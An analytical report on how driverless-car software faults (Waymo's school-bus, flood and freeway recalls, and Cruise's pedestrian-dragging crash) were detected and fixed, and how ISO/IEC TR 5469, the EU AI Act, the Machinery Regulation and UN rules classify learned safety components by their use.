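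Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. They are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are better evidence. CBS News reported a 20th citation as of 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January.

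That makes five more violations in about eight weeks. If school was in session for five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer. So the fix did not end the violations, but Austin's numbers are not enough to show whether it reduced them.

Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is a low standard, because Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 195 per school week. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week, or 0.8 percent of the total, so they were worse than average if they made up less than 0.8 percent of the traffic around the buses.

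They probably did. Even if Waymo had driven all of its 21.1 million Austin miles in a single year, those miles would make up 0.8 percent of the city's traffic only if the total were as low as 2.7 billion miles. Austin has about a million residents, and Americans drive nearly 10,000 miles a year per person, so the true total is probably several times higher. Some of that driving is on freeways, where school buses do not stop for children, but halving the total does not change the result. At one violation per school week, the approximate rate after the fix, the comparison is too close to give a clear answer.

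On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a completed recall was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed two school buses a week for the eight weeks before the fix was complete, and a third as many per week for the 32 school weeks afterwards. They would have passed 16 buses before and about 21 after, even though the fix had cut the weekly rate by two-thirds. The real totals would show whether this happened, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out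 that NHTSA's filing marks them as confidential.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case, in September 2025.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems from two generations of Waymo's technology. The affected versions go back to March 2022, so this weakness, unlike the school-bus fault, did not begin with a recent update.

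A car has to stop before it reaches deep water, because it can lose control there even at low speed. Slowing down, the usual precaution in an unfamiliar situation, is enough for a puddle.

Waymo restricted the cars' operational design domain (ODD) the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This protects the cars without using their cameras to estimate the water's depth, but it depends on a good weather forecast, which would not predict flooding from a burst water main. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required Waymo to amend its report once it could describe one.

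### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. Adding freeways to the operational design domain (ODD) gives the software less time for familiar tasks because the car is travelling faster. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph but 141 metres from 65 mph, so it has to recognise a row of cones from almost seven times as far away.

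It also adds priorities that can conflict. Ten priorities form 45 pairs, and adding five more for freeways raises the number to 105. Testing each new rule separately would leave most of the new pairs unexamined.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two batches of failures. Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix, from 11 and 19 April, in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

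Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. As with the school buses, the company had addressed one cause of the dangerous behaviour and then encountered another. An average crash rate would not show that seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day.

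Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update recognises construction zones better, prioritises them over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one, so their answers will also affect cars at freeway speeds.

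### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

An earlier crash involving Cruise, Waymo's former rival, showed that a standard safety manoeuvre can itself be dangerous. A driverless car normally responds to a crash or fault by reaching a "minimal risk condition", often by pulling out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

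Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the Cruise robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian to a manoeuvre "designed to enhance safety" and to the car's failure to detect her beneath it. His *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software had lost track of her after the first impact, and that her legs were partly in view of one camera.

Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles that November. An NHTSA summary quotes Cruise's explanation that the car might pull over when it should stay still, such as after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. In STPA terms, pulling over is unsafe when someone is under the car, and failing to pull over is unsafe after a minor bump in fast traffic. The software has to determine which situation it is in, but a collision can hide or damage the evidence it needs to do so.

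Even braking can be an unsafe control action. Cruise's next recall, in August 2024, covered 1,194 vehicles that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. Austin's experience shows that remote confirmation can be wrong, but it is still useful when the car stays still by default and the question concerns a rare event. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise did not volunteer that information to regulators.

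### Monitoring, staged release and recall

Waymo's three recalls show how quickly it responded in each case.

| | School buses | Flooded lanes | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Interim limits on driving | None listed | Same day | April, and again on 19 May |
| Software fix complete | 17 November 2025 | Not ready on 11 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
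| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

In the school-bus case, field monitoring detected a dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt, which crash statistics could not have done. But engineers did not find the cause until October, and Waymo did not approve a fix outside its normal release schedule until 30 October. The complete repair came 56 days after the first known event, and Waymo received 12 citations that it links to the fault. Austin counted more violations, which suggests either that Waymo's list was incomplete or that some cars passed buses for other reasons.

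A staged release, in which a few cars get new software first, limits the damage from a bad update but can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault would cause two school-bus violations a week across the whole fleet. If 5 percent of the cars run the new version for two weeks, the expected number of violations among them is 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, and the chance of seeing any is about 18 percent. In July, with schools closed, that chance would be close to zero. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses through the new software would be a better test, because engineers can run all of them before any car gets the update.

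Installing an update in stages also slows the repair. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus fix, which reduced the risk of introducing another fault but left the old one in cars still waiting for the update. Cruise avoided this trade-off after its crash because it had already stopped all driverless operation. It said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had installed its update in a supervised test fleet.

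Limiting where the cars drive is faster than either, and Waymo did this for floods and freeways. Austin ISD demanded a similar limit to protect children around school buses: Waymo would stop operating in the city from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the company cites its much lower rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, while an assistant chief of the district's police says that children are less safe when a Waymo passes a bus illegally.

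They could both be right. Stopping the service for eight hours a day would put some passengers into human-driven cars, which crash more often, so it might increase injuries overall. No developer could have given the guarantee, either. But Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school-bus stops when buses were using them. That would have resembled its flood restrictions and disrupted service much less than a citywide pause.

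The district helped Waymo test its cars in early December 2025, providing seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations afterwards. A parking lot is a good place to record different patterns of flashing lights, but it lacks the oncoming traffic and impatient drivers of East Oltorf Street. According to The Verge, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company was evaluating each incident and developing fixes, some of which were already in its software.

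In the school-bus case, every car had received the update before Waymo filed the recall report, so the recall repaired nothing. NHTSA had to prompt the company for information. On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025), director of the agency's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times the district had asked it to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's recall report then put the cause on public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

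That check began almost a year after the fix. Until then, the best public evidence about whether the fix worked came from the cameras on Austin's buses. The NTSB, which cannot order a recall, is still investigating the Austin incidents and intends to recommend ways to prevent more of them.

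## How an international report and EU law classify a learned component by its use

NHTSA examined Waymo's software after the cars were on the road. Standards bodies and the European Union have tried to decide before deployment how much scrutiny a learned component needs, and both start with what the component will be used for.

### Six usage levels and three technology classes

The main engineering scheme is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). When the report came out, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. The scheme is a non-binding example for engineers to adapt.

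A component's usage level describes its relationship to the safety system, meaning the equipment that keeps the machine in a safe state.

| Usage level | Role of the learned component |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make decisions, as with diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can decide automatically |
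| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that cannot |
| C | Has no safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Has no safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have segregated it |

A component's technology class describes how well engineers can assure its safety. For Class I, the existing safety standards are enough. For Class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify the missing requirements and methods. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

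At levels A1 to C, engineers can use Class I technology under existing standards and Class II technology with additional requirements, but they have no accepted way to use Class III. At level D they can use any class, because conventional safeguards control the risk. A component may also keep learning in service at level D. At the other levels, training has to finish before deployment because further learning changes the behaviour that engineers tested.

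The reinforcement learning controller at Yokkaichi would probably be at level C. The report's example of an indirect effect is a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act.

### A person detector in a robot cell

Suppose a neural network detects people in images from cameras above an unfenced robot arm. If the network stops the arm when somebody walks in, and nothing else would, the network is at level A1.

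The trained network counts as Class III unless its developer can name the properties it needs and show that it has them. One property might be a maximum rate of missed people for each kind of lighting, clothing and posture. Showing this is more realistic in a robot cell than on a road because the cameras are fixed and the lighting is steady. Showing that the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 entries into the cell takes about 3,000 recorded entries without a miss, by the rule of three. The recordings have to include people who are crouching or half hidden behind a crate.

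The network might instead display a warning to an operator, who decides whether to press the stop button. If there is no other safeguard, the warning is still part of the safety system even though the network cannot trigger the stop itself, so A2 fits best.

An independent laser scanner that stops the arm can lower the network's level, but only if the scanner is good enough on its own. Suppose people enter unexpectedly 10 times a year and the scanner fails to respond 1 time in 1,000 (invented figures). With the scanner alone, the arm fails to stop about once in 100 years. If the network also pauses the arm in 9 of the 10 entries, and the two devices fail independently, this happens about once in 1,000 years. A company that tolerates one such failure in 100 years can meet that limit without the network and place it at level C. If the company tolerates only one in 1,000 years, its safety case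 depends on the network, which then performs a safety function and belongs at A1.

Level D is stricter than it looks, but a network that counts visits for a shift planner would qualify if it ran on a separate computer that could not send commands to the arm or the scanner.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system whose classification is more doubtful. It predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. The researchers place their system at level D because an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic backs it up. The shutdown is a strong safeguard, but operators will presumably act on the predictions. A falsely reassuring prediction could delay them, and the shutdown would then have to act more often, which points to level C. The level matters because the researchers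 count the freedom to update the model online among the benefits of level D.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 contains the requirements, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples. It reached the committee draft stage, with comments closing on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

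### The AI Act's test for a safety component

The EU's AI Act has legal force. Under Article 6(1), an AI system connected with a product is "high-risk" if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws that the Act lists, or is itself such a product.
- That product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale.

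The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and introduced the current definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop as a safety component because of its purpose. The Commission illustrates the failure test with software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software's purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component,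 because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version was due by the end of the year.

The table applies both schemes to the detector. The classifications are illustrative, and a regulator might disagree with some of them.

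| Use of the detector | Usage level | Safety component under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the arm, with no other safeguard | A1 | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Warns an operator, with no other safeguard | A2 | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Pauses the arm to protect people, with an adequate scanner behind it | C | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Speeds the arm up when the cell looks empty, with no other safeguard | A1 in effect | Yes, because its failure endangers people |
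| Counts visits for planning, on a separate computer, with the scanner in place | D | No |

The two schemes classify a detector differently when it is there to protect people and an adequate scanner backs it up. The scanner removes most of the danger from a detector failure, but the detector's purpose is still to protect people. A company that adds the detector purely as an extra precaution can therefore take on legal duties it would avoid by leaving the detector out.

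### Which law sets the duties

Being high-risk leads to different duties in different products, because the AI Act divides its list of product laws into two sections.

The Act applies directly to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. These requirements cover both a network that detects people in a lift doorway and an insulin controller. In the United States, the insulin controller falls under the FDA's device categories instead.

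Section B covers products that remain under their own regulators. The Act's full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the laws it amends for cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and ship equipment, among others. Most of the Act does not apply to these products. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. So a pedestrian detector in a car comes under vehicle law, and a network in an aircraft under the rules that EASA is developing.

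The robot cell is machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until that regulation has its own standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act as evidence that they comply.

### Safety functions that evolve

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 has its own rules for machine learning. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", an independent body must assess it, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions.

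The wording clearly covers a detector that keeps learning at the customer's factory. It is less clear whether it covers one whose parameters the manufacturer fixes before delivery, as most developers do. On a narrow reading, such a detector is not covered because it no longer evolves. It would still be on the regulation's list of higher-risk products as a device designed to detect people. However, manufacturers can assess such devices themselves if harmonised standards (those the EU recognises for this purpose) cover all the relevant requirements. As long as no such standard covers trained networks, the manufacturer needs an independent assessor on either reading.

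The regulation therefore provides a way to approve a detector that stops the arm and keeps learning in service, although TR 5469 excludes such a detector.

### Dates after the 2026 changes

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, partly because the standards that companies needed to show compliance were late. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for AI in regulated products were due to start on 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them by a year.

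| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and machinery moves to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where it will limit overlapping duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for products in Section A, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

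The Machinery Regulation may apply for about a year and a half without the added AI requirements, though its own rules on self-evolving behaviour will already be in force.

If a lift maker lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the AI system's design. Retraining a learned component might count as such a change. A maker that finds its door detector missing people in wheelchairs would then have a financial reason to put off retraining it.

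### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's two main elements, a safety case for the vehicle and a safety management system for the company. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some lighter vehicles, and it is numbered 185 in the final documents, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

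The forum adopted two regulations, according to the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, as European countries do. The other is a common text that countries with different systems, including the United States, can write into their own law. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so these would take effect in early 2027. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

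The regulation sets common performance requirements without grading each component by its role. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes it as technology neutral and "use-case agnostic". Usage levels would add little here because, with nobody in the car to correct a mistake, the network that detects pedestrians nearly always makes safety decisions. A safety case is suited to the harder task of showing that the whole vehicle is safe enough on the roads where it will drive.

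### Differences between sites

One objection to classification is that it hides differences between sites. A detector that stops a small, slow arm and one that stops a metal press are both classified as A1. A network that works well in one warehouse may miss people in another with dimmer lights and a shiny floor. The AI Act's requirement for third-party assessment adds to this problem because it depends on the category of product, not on where the customer installs it.

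Defenders of classification by use can reply that a class only determines which methods and duties apply. Engineers still rate the risk of each installation and set a separate integrity level for the safety function. Under the Commission's draft, failure is also assessed in the context of the product, which is why the gas burner and the heating schedule are classified differently.

The reply works well for severity, which engineers have long experience rating, but less well for the network's performance, because the 3,000 test entries from the old site may not represent the new one. An assessor should therefore assign a technology class to a detector under stated conditions and reconsider it when those conditions change.

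### Components with an advisory label

Providers state the intended purpose of their own products, so they have an incentive to describe a detector as operator assistance. The Omnibus appears to help them because it excludes components used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience.

But the exclusion does not apply if the component's failure would endanger people. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the Commission's draft, a system with a disclaimer may still be high-risk if the provider's marketing encourages high-risk uses.

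These answers leave one gap. Whether a missed person is in danger depends partly on the operator. An operator may stop watching the cell after months of reliable warnings, as drivers may with Tesla's software, but the provider can still argue that the operator should have been watching.

A useful test is to assume that the network gives the worst possible output at the worst moment and that the operator reacts as a tired person would. The network can be called advisory only if the scanner still stops the arm before it hurts anyone.

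### The cost of overlapping rules

Before the Omnibus, a company that built a person-detection network into a robot was subject to both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers could reasonably complain about having to document the same network twice.

The case for keeping both laws is that ordinary product rules were not written to address unpredictable model behaviour or poor training data. The AI Act also lets companies add its checks to their existing risk and quality systems, which avoids some of the duplication.

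The EU compromised by removing machinery from the Act's direct regime while keeping products in Section A under it. The Commission can now lift individual duties for Section A products where the product law gives at least equal protection. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the machinery change came at short notice and long remained contentious. According to Mondaq (2026), disagreement over the list of product laws delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April.

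The compromise should make compliance easier for a company that only builds robots. A supplier that sells the same detector for robot cells and lift doors may gain much less, because it now has to follow two sets of rules. The European Union requires both sets to provide a consistent level of protection, but the Commission has until August 2028 to put the machinery requirements in place, so nobody can yet check whether the protection will match.
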